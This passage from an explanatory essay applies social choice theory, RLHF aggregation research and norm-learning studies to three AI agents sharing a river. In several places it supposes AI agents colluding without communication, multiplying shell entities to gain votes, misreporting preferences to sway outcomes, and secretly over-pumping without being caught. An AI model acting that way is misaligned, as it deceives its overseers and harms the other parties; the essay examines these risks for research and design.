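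A shared model can still reduce the number of independent voices. Kulveit suggests picking up two toothpicks and making the right hand fight the left. A real fight is hard because each hand "knows" too much about the other's plans. AIs with similar training might likewise coordinate without communicating. The shared model also fills gaps in the city's, the farms' and the trust's instructions with the same assumptions, so its developer's choices could affect all three sets of scores.

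### Ways to set the count

Counting legal owners is the simplest defence against copying. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent in a market, and any agent it helps to create, should have an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The farms' two agents would then share one vote, and P would win again by 19 to 18. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of link "thin" identity, as opposed to "thick" identity, which identifies an AI agent by its own stable goals.

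But owners can multiply too. People already set up subsidiaries of subsidiaries to obscure who is responsible, and Arbel and colleagues warn that AIs may do the same by adding more entities. They add that even people who mean no harm would prefer their agents to be hard to trace. If the cooperative's farms each registered as a separate company, each would get a vote, and one vote per owner would no longer help the river. It isn't clear that this would be cheating, since the rule gives a city of 100,000 people the same vote as a trust with five trustees.

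Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, and that can act only by using a secure digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's money. Over time, each A-corp would behave like a single agent. This prediction is theoretical. Even if it holds, one person could own ten A-corps, so a fair count would have to be based on the people who own the companies.

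Shulman and Bostrom suggest making anyone who creates copies of themselves share their vote with the copies, a remedy that works even for minds without owners. They defend it by asking what people would do if humans could duplicate themselves at will, and they expect that constitutions would soon change to stop whoever could afford the most duplicates from winning elections. The rule seems fair when the copies are made, but less fair later if they have interests and have lived separate lives. After ten rounds of doubling, each copy would have 1/1,024 of a vote because of how its ancestors came to exist.

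Another option is to count independent sources of preference, so that agents following the same instructions count once, whoever owns them. This would catch both the copied agent and the shell company. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to search their records for suspicious patterns among supposedly independent agents, and a river authority could search its voting records in a similar way. But a cheat could give each copy slightly different instructions so that their scores no longer match. The rule could also cost honest members their votes. Two farms that have never been in contact may give identical scores because the same drought threatens both, and each deserves its own vote.

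Weighting takes a different approach, by giving members unequal votes on purpose. Weighting by stake, in the sense of money invested or deposited, discourages fake members because each one costs something, but it lets the rich buy influence. Weighting by exposure to harm favours those with the most to lose, including outsiders. It also rewards exaggeration, and it could even encourage a member to build on the flood plain. The results can be very sensitive to the weights. Let v be the weight of the fishing village, with everyone else at 1:

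P = 19 + 2v, Q = 18 + 4v, R = 14 + 9v

P wins if v is below 0.5, Q wins if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and R wins if it is higher, so whoever measures the village's exposure effectively chooses the plan.

Weighting values by exposure has a further problem if AI agents count for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such a mind could claim an enormous loss from any plan it disliked. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one mind that outweighs a human and many minds that do so together. Sharing votes among copies addresses the second case but doesn't limit a single mind with a huge claim. Giving every mind an equal say would limit that claim, but Shulman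 and Bostrom note that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Weights based on bargaining power would avoid this but come close to "might makes right".

Finally, the members could fix the weights in advance, before anyone makes copies or knows which plans will be proposed. They would then gain nothing by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason why even very unequal parties might agree to this. If digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, someone who cares only about total welfare would find this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might still get over 90% of what they could want, because total resources would be so vast. Shulman and Bostrom admit that it is harder to stop the stronger side from breaking the agreement later.

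The river has no such surplus to share, so fixed weights would leave some members with losses. The weights would also go out of date as the city grew or farms closed, and members would have a strong incentive to split into more companies just before the cut-off date. Still, giving each verified owner a fixed vote, shared among any copies, and giving the village a stated weight would be harder to manipulate than counting agents. The members would have to defend the village's weight in public, and they should do so before they see the scores, because anyone who knows that 0.5 and 0.8 are the turning points will argue for the number that suits them.

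## Combining the members' values into one objective

Suppose the members agree to leave out the village and to count the city, the farms and the trust equally. They still need a shared objective, a single ranking or score of outcomes for the whole river system to pursue. To produce one, they need an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for combining their separate preferences or judgments. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of these rules, also matters to AI developers, because anyone who trains one model on many people's judgments applies an aggregation rule, knowingly or not.

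### Four rules for one decision

Majority voting on two plans at a time is the most familiar rule. The city and the trust prefer P to Q, the city and the farms prefer Q to R, and the farms and the trust prefer R to P, so each plan loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even when each member's own ranking is consistent. The members could hold two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining plan. But the plan that skips the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting would choose the plan.

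The other three rules use the scores.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | beats Q | beats R | beats P | none |
| Sum of the scores | 19 | 18 | 14 | P |
| Nash product | 80 | 120 | 0 | Q |
| Best worst score | 1 | 2 | 0 | Q |

Adding the scores counts every point equally, whichever member gets it. The worst-score rule compares plans only by their lowest score, and it picks Q because nobody scores Q below 2. The Nash product multiplies the scores, so a plan that is nearly worthless to one member gets a low result even if the others like it a lot.

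The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Nash considered two parties who each have a fallback, the score they get if talks fail, and set four conditions for a reasonable deal. No other available deal can be better for both parties. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. The deal must stay the same if one party's scores are measured in different units, and also if deals that the parties would have passed over anyway are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. The result extends to three parties if all of them must consent.

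The table assumes that every fallback is 0. If the wetland could survive without an agreement, so that the trust's fallback was 2, Q would offer the trust no gain. The products would become 60, 0 and 0, and P would win. Since the trust scores P at 8 and Q at 2, it has an incentive to claim that it doesn't need a deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this incentive to exaggerate among the unsolved problems of bargaining over a shared machine.

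Nash also let the parties agree on a lottery. If the members toss a coin between P and Q, their expected scores are 8, 5.5 and 5. The product rises to 220 and the lowest score to 5, so the coin toss is better than any single plan by both of those rules. Its sum is 18.5, slightly lower than P's. But once the coin lands, either the farms score 1 or the trust scores 2. If the plan can change each year, alternating between P and Q would give the same averages without a permanent loser.

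### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least two members and three options, no rule for turning members' rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions.

| Condition | In plain words | Relaxing it on the river |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Consider only plans that differ in how much water they leave, if each member has an ideal amount and likes a plan less the further it is from that. Majority cycles then can't occur |
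| A complete and consistent ranking | The group compares every pair, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C | Declare P, Q and R tied, or draw lots |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group | Overrule a wish that all three members share, which few people would want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of A and B depends only on how members rank those two | Let opinions about R affect the choice between P and Q |
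| No dictator | There is no member whose preferences the group always follows | Let one member decide |

Majority voting on the river fails only the second condition. Choosing only a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't avoid the problem, because a similar theorem covers that case.

The usual way out is to weaken independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that groups working only with rankings have to do this if they want to avoid dictators, ruling cliques and vetoes. Many rules then become available, and they disagree. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

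| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A wins. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, and B wins. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24. Weakening independence, as Borda does, lets an option that doesn't win change the order of the other two. If A dropped out, B would beat C by 13 votes to 10.

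### Incentives to misreport

Arrow took the rankings as given, but members can lie about their preferences. Under the Nash product, Q beats P by 120 to 80. If the city reports a score of 3 for Q instead of 6, Q's product falls to 60 and the city gets P, its favourite. Lying can also backfire. Under the sum, the trust might report 0 for both P and Q, hoping to get R. The totals would then be 11 for P, 16 for Q and 14 for R, and the trust would end up with Q, its worst plan.

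The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost no rule removes the temptation to misreport preferences. If a rule accepts all possible preferences, picks one option without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, it can prevent members from ever gaining by misreporting only if it is a dictatorship. Gibbard's version covers scores as well as rankings, so switching between them doesn't solve the problem.

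Some narrower questions can be decided without rewarding misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who would rate an AI's answer 3 out of 10 while two others rate it 6. If the group takes the average, the evaluator can report 0 and pull the result from 5 down to 4. If the group takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategy-proof, meaning that misreporting never helps, as long as each person only wants the group's number to be close to their own. This doesn't solve the river's problem, because a choice among P, Q and R isn't a choice of one number.

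Members who know little about each other's preferences will also find it harder to gain by lying. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance, and their warning applies even more to AI agents, because the city's agent could guess the other members' scores and test thousands of false reports before the meeting.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Arrow's conditions exclude information about how strongly members prefer one plan to another. If members score the plans and a point means the same thing to each of them, adding the scores gives a consistent group ranking, respects unanimity, ignores irrelevant plans and has no dictator. In 1955, John Harsanyi gave a deeper argument for adding.

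His theorem assumes that each member's choices among lotteries are consistent enough to amount to maximising the expected value of some score, and that the group's choices are too. Everyone uses the same probabilities. Finally, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that, apart from a constant, the group's score is a weighted sum of the members' scores:

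W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃

The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers any lottery that is better for some members and worse for none.

To see why, we can write each plan as a list of the members' scores, so that P is (10, 1, 8) and Q is (6, 10, 2). If two lotteries have the same list of expected scores, every member is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's score therefore depends only on the list. A coin toss between P and Q has the list (8, 5.5, 5), halfway between the two. Since the group also maximises an expected score, it must give the coin toss a score halfway between its scores for P and Q. A function that treats all mixtures this way has to be linear, so the group's score is a weighted sum of the members' scores.

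The Nash product fails this test because it gives the coin toss a score of 220, while the scores for P and Q average 100. Supporters of the product can reply that groups shouldn't have to treat lotteries this way. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a coin toss can be fairer than handing a prize to one of two people with equal claims, and a weighted sum can't reflect that difference.

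Someone who accepts the theorem still has to choose the weights, which is hard because a member's scores have no natural unit. The farms could double all their scores without changing the preferences they describe, but the totals would change just as they did when the farms ran a second agent, and Q would win. Under the Nash product, doubling the farms' scores doubles every product, so Q still wins.

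One common remedy is to set each member's worst plan to 0 and its best to 10. The totals are then 17.5 for P, 16 for Q and 13.3 for R. This assumes that all three members have the same amount at stake, although a bad plan might bankrupt a farm and only disappoint a trustee. The scale also depends on which plans are being considered. Adding a plan that would ruin the farms would bring the farms' scores for P, Q and R close together, so an option that nobody wants could change the result. Arrow's independence condition was meant to prevent this.

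### When members expect different weather

Harsanyi assumes that the members agree on probabilities. Suppose instead that the city puts the chance of a wet year at 0.8, the farms put it at 0.2, and they are considering a reservoir. In a wet year, it would hold back floods but cover fields, so the city would gain 4 points and the farms would lose 5. In a dry year, it would irrigate the fields, so the farms would gain 4 points, but the city would lose 5. Each expects a gain of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2, so both are in favour. Yet their combined score falls by 1 in either case, so a group that weights them equally would reject the reservoir whatever it believed about the rain.

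Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. When members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group can have one set of beliefs, maximise one expected score and accept whatever all its members prefer only by copying a single member. Mongin later argued that agreement like that on the reservoir is spurious, since the two sides support the project only because they disagree about the weather. On this view, their agreement has little authority and the group may overrule it.

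Critch dropped the single set of beliefs instead. In his 2017 paper, two parties with different beliefs build a machine to act for both of them. A policy for the machine is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proved that an efficient policy always picks the action that maximises

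w₁ · P₁(observed) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observed) · E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(observed) is the probability the first party gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and E₁[U₁] is the score the first party would now expect from the action. So the machine multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. If the parties have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

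If the city and the farms start with equal weights and the year is wet, the city's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the farms' weight becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A second wet year with the same forecasts would move them to about 0.94 and 0.06.

The proof uses an imaginary coin, flipped before anything happens, that decides which of the two parties is right about both the facts and the values. Critch shows that a policy is efficient exactly when it is the best policy for a machine that doesn't know how the coin fell. Such a machine would treat each observation as evidence about the coin and give more weight to the beliefs of the party that predicted the observation better. Because the coin also decides whose values are right, the machine would give more weight to that party's values too.

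Critch's example shows how fixed weights can leave everyone expecting less. A robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each score a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With fixed and roughly equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, for 20 each. Very unequal weights would leave one of them with even less.

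It is much less clear that the loser would still accept the deal afterwards. If we leave out the trust for simplicity, the city and the farms would choose Q under equal weights, because it scores 8 against 5.5 for P. After one wet year, P leads by 8.2 to 6.8, and switching to it cuts the farms' own score from 10 to 1. But the farms took a bet that they thought was good, and a dry year would have raised their weight to 0.8. That is a reason to hold them to the deal, just as a homeowner can't reclaim insurance premiums because the house didn't burn down.

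Critch assumes that the machine will carry out the policy the parties chose. An insurer can go to court to enforce a contract, but on the river each member can switch off its own agent. The farms would stay for their single point if their fallback were 0, but would leave if it were 2. They could also complain that a wet year proves little, since they had expected one year in five to be wet, and that predicting rain better doesn't make the city more deserving of water. A minimum weight for each member would make the deal easier to keep, but would give up some of the gains that made it attractive.

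### When judgments have to be consistent

The members may also have to make joint judgments, for instance because a regulator wants to know their reasons. Suppose they agree to cut pumping if and only if both the river will run low this summer and a low river would damage the wetland.

| Member | The river will run low | A low river would damage the wetland | Pumping should be cut |
|---|---|---|---|
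| City | Yes | No | No |
| Farm cooperative | No | Yes | No |
| Wetland trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more has to judge at least two propositions and the claim that both are true. No rule can always turn the members' consistent judgments into complete and consistent group judgments while treating all members alike and all propositions alike. Treating propositions alike means that the group's judgment on each one depends only on the members' judgments on that one, and in the same way for every proposition.

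The last condition is the easiest to give up. In the premise-based procedure, the members vote on the two reasons and derive the conclusion from the results. The group then cuts pumping, although two of its three members are against it. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the cut, reject it, and have no agreed reasons to give the regulator. The group could instead require unanimity, but then it would often have no opinion.

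Pettit concluded from this that a group that has to be consistent over time must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and that this is a large part of what makes it an agent in its own right. So a distributed mind that gives reliable reasons will occasionally overrule its members, and they should know this before they join. Members can also manipulate the premise-based procedure by lying. The city, which opposes the cut, could falsely claim to expect a high river, and the first reason would fail by two votes to one.

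### What training on human feedback does with disagreement

These results reached AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that gives every answer y a score r(y). The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring y to z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The method treats disagreement between people as noise around one true score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people actually want different things, fitting a single score to their preferences amounts to taking a vote.

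The hidden voting rule is the Borda count. If the data are complete and the reward model can give each answer any score, the rewards rank answers by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. If the three river members were the annotators, P, Q and R would tie, because each is first for one member, second for another and last for the third. The plans would then get equal rewards, so training would not change which one the language model recommends. Many developers first reduce the annotators' votes to a majority label, which replaces Borda with the Copeland rule. This rule counts how many pairwise contests an answer wins, and the river plans would tie again because each wins exactly one.

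Borda is also vulnerable to near-duplicate options. Suppose Q′, a slightly worse version of Q, is added. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, P gets 5, Q gets 6, R gets 4 and Q′ gets 3. Adding Q′ makes Q win outright, even though nobody prefers Q′ to Q. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural risk for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbors, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

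Real reward models can't score each answer independently, which causes further problems. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are a weighted sum of an answer's features in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They proved that the standard method, and a broad family of similar methods, can violate unanimity, meaning that the reward model scores one answer higher even though every annotator prefers the other. The reward model's ranking can also contradict majority preferences that are consistent with one another.

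*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the smallest example, which needs only one annotator. For illustration, suppose she values an answer at half its first feature plus its second. Answer A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.1, 0.1), so their values are 0.5, 0 and 0.05. The reward model has a limited total weight to spread over the two features. Scoring A far ahead reduces its errors most, so training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. C then scores about −0.09 and falls below B, although the annotator prefers C to B. With several annotators, disagreement can have the same effect without any explicit limit, because it keeps the weights small.

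More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy found the same unanimity failure for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. They could guarantee unanimity for simple weighted sums if the comparisons covered all directions evenly and the two answers in every pair were the same distance apart, but real datasets wouldn't fully meet these requirements. Ge and colleagues designed a rule, based on Copeland, that satisfies both conditions as long as a weighted sum can reproduce each annotator's ranking.

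These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, offer some evidence from real annotators. Their method penalises a reward model for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong, and on one dataset it produced 16.12% fewer violations than the standard fit. This suggests that the problem occurs in practice and that penalties alone don't eliminate it. They also found a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but they say it can be corrected and the theorem still holds.

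Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first. A developer can't tell which case applies from one comparison per person, because an indifferent population and a bitterly divided one both split evenly. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough. This suggests that asking better questions could achieve more than using a cleverer voting rule.

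Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does without scores and looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time to those of any rival policy. When the preferences form a cycle, the policy randomises. In the river case, it would recommend each plan a third of the time. Its worst-case loss of total welfare is close to the smallest possible for methods that use only anonymous comparisons. That is a good property in a chatbot, but only one plan for the river can be carried out at a time.

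### Strategic and pluralistic training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that misreporting is also a problem in training. With existing methods, a single strategic annotator among k can make the learned policy substantially misaligned. The paper also proves that any fully strategy-proof method must do k times worse than the best policy, so the loss in performance grows with the group. Its proposed method, which uses a cautious form of the median, is only approximately strategy-proof, but it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples increase, provided the data cover enough cases.

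According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), standard training comes close to a strategy-proof vote on one issue at a time if annotators can only choose which answer they prefer and always choose the same way. Annotators can manipulate the result when how consistently they choose signals the strength of their preferences, but a developer needs that same information to maximise welfare.

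Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation rule explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the answers, a published rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative population would rate an answer, and the rule combines the predictions. They report no experiments on either version. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) tests a more modest method, in which AI simulators label most comparisons and scarce human labels are directed to the people for whom they will do the most good, according to a chosen welfare objective. Training on four collections of role-play data improved predictions of people's preferences, including those of people whose data the model had not seen.

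Other pluralistic methods avoid a single objective by training a reward model for each group, offering several answers side by side, or adapting to the individual user. This may be the best response to disagreement when people can each have their own answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to a dinner party that splits up and goes to different restaurants. They add that separate AI systems with different goals may later come into conflict, which is roughly where the river's three agents started.

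### Which of these limits bind in practice

Arrow's theorem probably limits the choice of rule less than its fame suggests. Most people will accept a rule that violates independence, even though it gives some influence to whoever proposes plans. On the river, fixing the list of plans before anyone reports a score could limit that influence. Violations of unanimity should also be rare with thousands of annotators, who seldom all agree on anything. They matter more when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, that each "vote" on an AI's answers, and the river's three members are a similar case.

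Misreporting seems to be a more serious limit when no one controls the system. A paid annotator usually has little to gain from one model's behaviour, but the farms could lose most of a year's income, and nobody on the river can check the others' true scores. Differences in belief cause less trouble in a single decision, because the members can often buy a forecast they all trust. They cause more trouble in an agreement that has to last through ten years of changing weather.

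Comparing members' scores may be a harder problem than any impossibility theorem. Every rule that adds scores needs a common unit, and no experiment can establish that one point to the farms equals one point to the trust. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, endorses the view that aggregation can simply move value choices elsewhere, and argues that appealing to a fair process moves them again, since people must then define "fair". That is too pessimistic about groups whose members would accept many different procedures. But even in the river example, with only three members and three plans, changing the rule, the scale or the fallback can switch the result between P and Q.

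## Agreeing on rules where no shared objective can be agreed

The city, the farms and the trust may not need a common score. Suppose they agree that each may take at most 20% of the river's flow, which leaves the 40% the river needs. They also agree to publish their meter readings, to warn the others before building anything large, and to take disputes to a mediator. Nobody has to decide how many points to the farms equal one point to the trust, and each member can pursue its own aims within the limits. Compliance is also easier to check, because the others can read a meter but can't tell whether the city really scores Plan Q at 6.

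Rules don't remove every joint decision. The members can't each build half a dam, so for P, Q and R they would still need a vote, a lottery or a rota, and a vote brings back the problems of aggregation. But if the limits cover most of what the members do, they will have far fewer joint decisions to make.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The philosopher John Rawls explained how such an agreement could last in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). People with different religions and moral outlooks can accept the same principles of justice for different reasons. For example, a believer may support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may support it because the state should not judge beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a mere *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests on self-interest and may collapse when circumstances change. The farms and the trust have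 only such a truce if the farms respect the trust's share just because the trust has better lawyers.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks for less agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes how people settle legal disputes by agreeing on a result and a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. He says that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. The city and the trust could agree that a factory should clean up the dye it spilled because whoever makes a mess should clear it up, without deciding whether the real wrong was the damage to property or the harm to fish.

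People can also agree on an abstract phrase and leave the details for later. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers phrases like "equality under the law" crucial to making constitutions. For the river's agents, though, "take at most 20%" is a much more useful instruction than "use water fairly", which each would interpret to suit its owner.

### Where agents should get the rules from

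Three groups of researchers have developed versions of this idea for AI. These versions differ mainly in what an agent should rely on when nobody has given it a clear rule.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) want agents to learn what is appropriate in each setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent. They define a norm as behaviour encouraged among strangers by a customary pattern of approval and disapproval. Some norms are explicit, like laws, while others are hard to put into words, like how close to stand to someone. They argue that societies work despite deep disagreement because people share ways of resolving conflicts.

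Their later essay, *Societal and technological progress* (2025), rejects the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics under ideal conditions. Many disagreements have survived more education and debate, so the essay advises designers to treat disagreement as normal. It recommends that agents have rich information about their surroundings and keep learning from feedback, that communities be able to adapt them, and that several overlapping authorities share control over what counts as appropriate. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people follow norms by, in effect, asking "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and completing the pattern, much as a language model continues a text. If this is right, an agent can follow norms without a score to maximise.

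Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, starts from self-interested agents instead. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell ask what would lead such agents to punish the same acts. Their answer is a "classification institution", such as a court, a council or an established custom, that marks acts as acceptable or not. If everyone expects the others to shun offenders, obeying is in each agent's interest. Agents therefore need normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions such as criticism, lost business or fines, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust.

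An agent is ε-competent if, across a range of communities, its results differ by at most ε from those of an agent that already knows the rules. Competence is separate from compliance, which means following the rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. If the farms' agent pumped too much at night and never got caught, it could be very competent without being compliant.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. They worry that what people value gets lost between the two. For example, a person wants meaningful connection, but a platform records daily active users and investors see quarterly revenue. Preferences alone add to this loss because they show what someone chose but not why, so a compulsive habit can look like a considered value. Written principles can leave the right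 action unclear. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to help them pass or help them learn.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured records of what people care about, their reasons, and how their values fit together. Their main example is moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Someone who starts by quoting the Bible may, on reflection, care most that she can consult mentors she trusts. Participants then judge which values would be wiser to follow in that case, and an algorithm combines their judgments. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and the result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

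That is encouraging, but agreeing about a chatbot's reply is easier than giving up water. Combining the judgments is also a form of aggregation, so this proposal departs less from a shared objective than the other two do. Edelman and colleagues themselves call work on thick models "still mostly theoretical".

| Approach | The river's rules | What they leave open | An unforeseen drought |
|---|---|---|---|
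| Leibo and colleagues | Pumping limits, plus local customs that agents learn | What to do when customs conflict | Agents do what seems appropriate and adjust when others object |
| Hadfield and her co-authors | Pumping limits, plus a panel that all members recognise | Cases the panel hasn't decided | Agents ask the panel and avoid dealing with anyone who ignores it |
| Edelman and colleagues | Pumping limits, plus each member's reasons for them | How to rank reasons that conflict | Agents look for new limits that serve the same reasons |

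### A drought the rules did not foresee

Suppose the river normally carries 100 units of water a day, so each member can take 20 and 40 remain. In a severe drought it carries only 50. Each member may now take 10, which leaves 20. The wetland needs at least 30 to keep from drying out, so it dies even though everyone obeys the rules. Fixed limits of 20 units each would be worse, because the members could empty the river without breaking them. To leave 30 units in the river, the members would have to share the other 20, and no rule sets each member's share.

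Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation, and almost all real contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these contracts to the rewards that designers give AI systems, which also leave things out. People fill the gaps in contracts with law and custom, so the paper proposes that AI systems should learn to avoid acts their community would penalize, even if their reward doesn't cover those acts. But laws and customs have gaps too, which is why the Knight First Amendment Institute essay emphasizes institutions that can settle unclear cases.

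Agents of the kind Leibo and colleagues describe would find no local custom for the drought, but a language model trained on accounts of many other communities that shared scarce water could suggest a sensible start. Hadfield and her co-authors would have the members set up a "Model Specification Institution", perhaps a jury or a panel of experts, to maintain the standards and answer agents' questions as they arise. The institution would give a definite answer, but a panel that decides every unforeseen case comes close to setting the whole system's goals, which is one of a controller's powers.

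With a thick record, the agents could see that the trust wanted the 40% limit to keep the wetland alive, and that leaving 20 units would defeat the limit's purpose. The record would help less if the farms had also written that no family should lose its land after one bad year, and 20 units weren't enough to prevent that. A shared objective would rank all the options at once, provided its scores covered droughts, but the top-ranked option could be to cut off the farms completely.

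### Learning rules that nobody has written down

Two of these approaches depend on agents picking up norms from other people's reactions, and recent tests suggest agents aren't very good at it. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer agent into simulated places, such as a café, where a hidden, arbitrary norm applied to everyone, such as which door to use. A red cross marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps, the agent had to complete new tasks in the same setting without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%.

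The agents learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must keep away from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule in 173 moves without being punished, but changed its mind only after it was penalized itself. On the river, an agent that learned this way might have to damage the wetland to discover the limit. The test was easier than real life in some respects, since the norms never changed and every sanction was immediate and public.

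*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness. Its newcomer could see other agents' reasoning on exam questions only if its own messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Remembering earlier discussions wasn't enough to learn the norm. Adding a separate component for working out norms helped, but the results varied a lot. When the other agents also had pointless habits, the newcomer copied those too, even when the researchers penalised it. An agent on the river could similarly mistake the farms' habit of pumping on Tuesdays for a rule, or copy a habit of under-reporting.

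An agent may do better by learning which institution to consult about the rules. In *Normative Modules* (2024), agents criticised each other for harvesting the wrong crop, and a newcomer used the criticism to learn which of several institutions the community followed. For now, though, the members should write down any rule whose violation would do serious harm. Writing a rule down won't ensure that agents obey it, so it will still need enforcement.

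### Unjust rules and people outside the agreement

Community enforcement is poor evidence that a norm is fair. Suppose that, by long custom, the farms take their water first because their ancestors owned most of the land. An agent that was good at learning norms would learn this one and help enforce it. Leibo and colleagues accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour, and Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can sustain almost any arbitrary rule.

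Hadfield and her co-authors reply that a democratic community's main institution has to respect everyone's equal worth, and that the community's members must be able to change it. They point out that legislatures and courts can reform norms without destroying social order, as when the law began to require businesses to serve customers of all races. But their basic theory explains stable societies of any kind, so the commitment to equal worth has to come from outside the theory.

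Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist. They argue that although the content of norms varies, people can still study which ways of handling conflict work. They would also let the developer of a shared base model keep some fundamental safety limits while communities adapt the rest. This could prevent the worst abuses, but someone has to choose the limits, and Leibo and colleagues doubt that there is a universal standard for doing so.

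Edelman and colleagues are better placed to criticise the farms' custom, because they want norms to have reasons that people can examine. They object that a bare list of preferences makes the abolition of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste. Leibo and colleagues would answer that communities also disagree about what counts as a good reason. They do, but a stated reason at least gives the city and the trust something to challenge.

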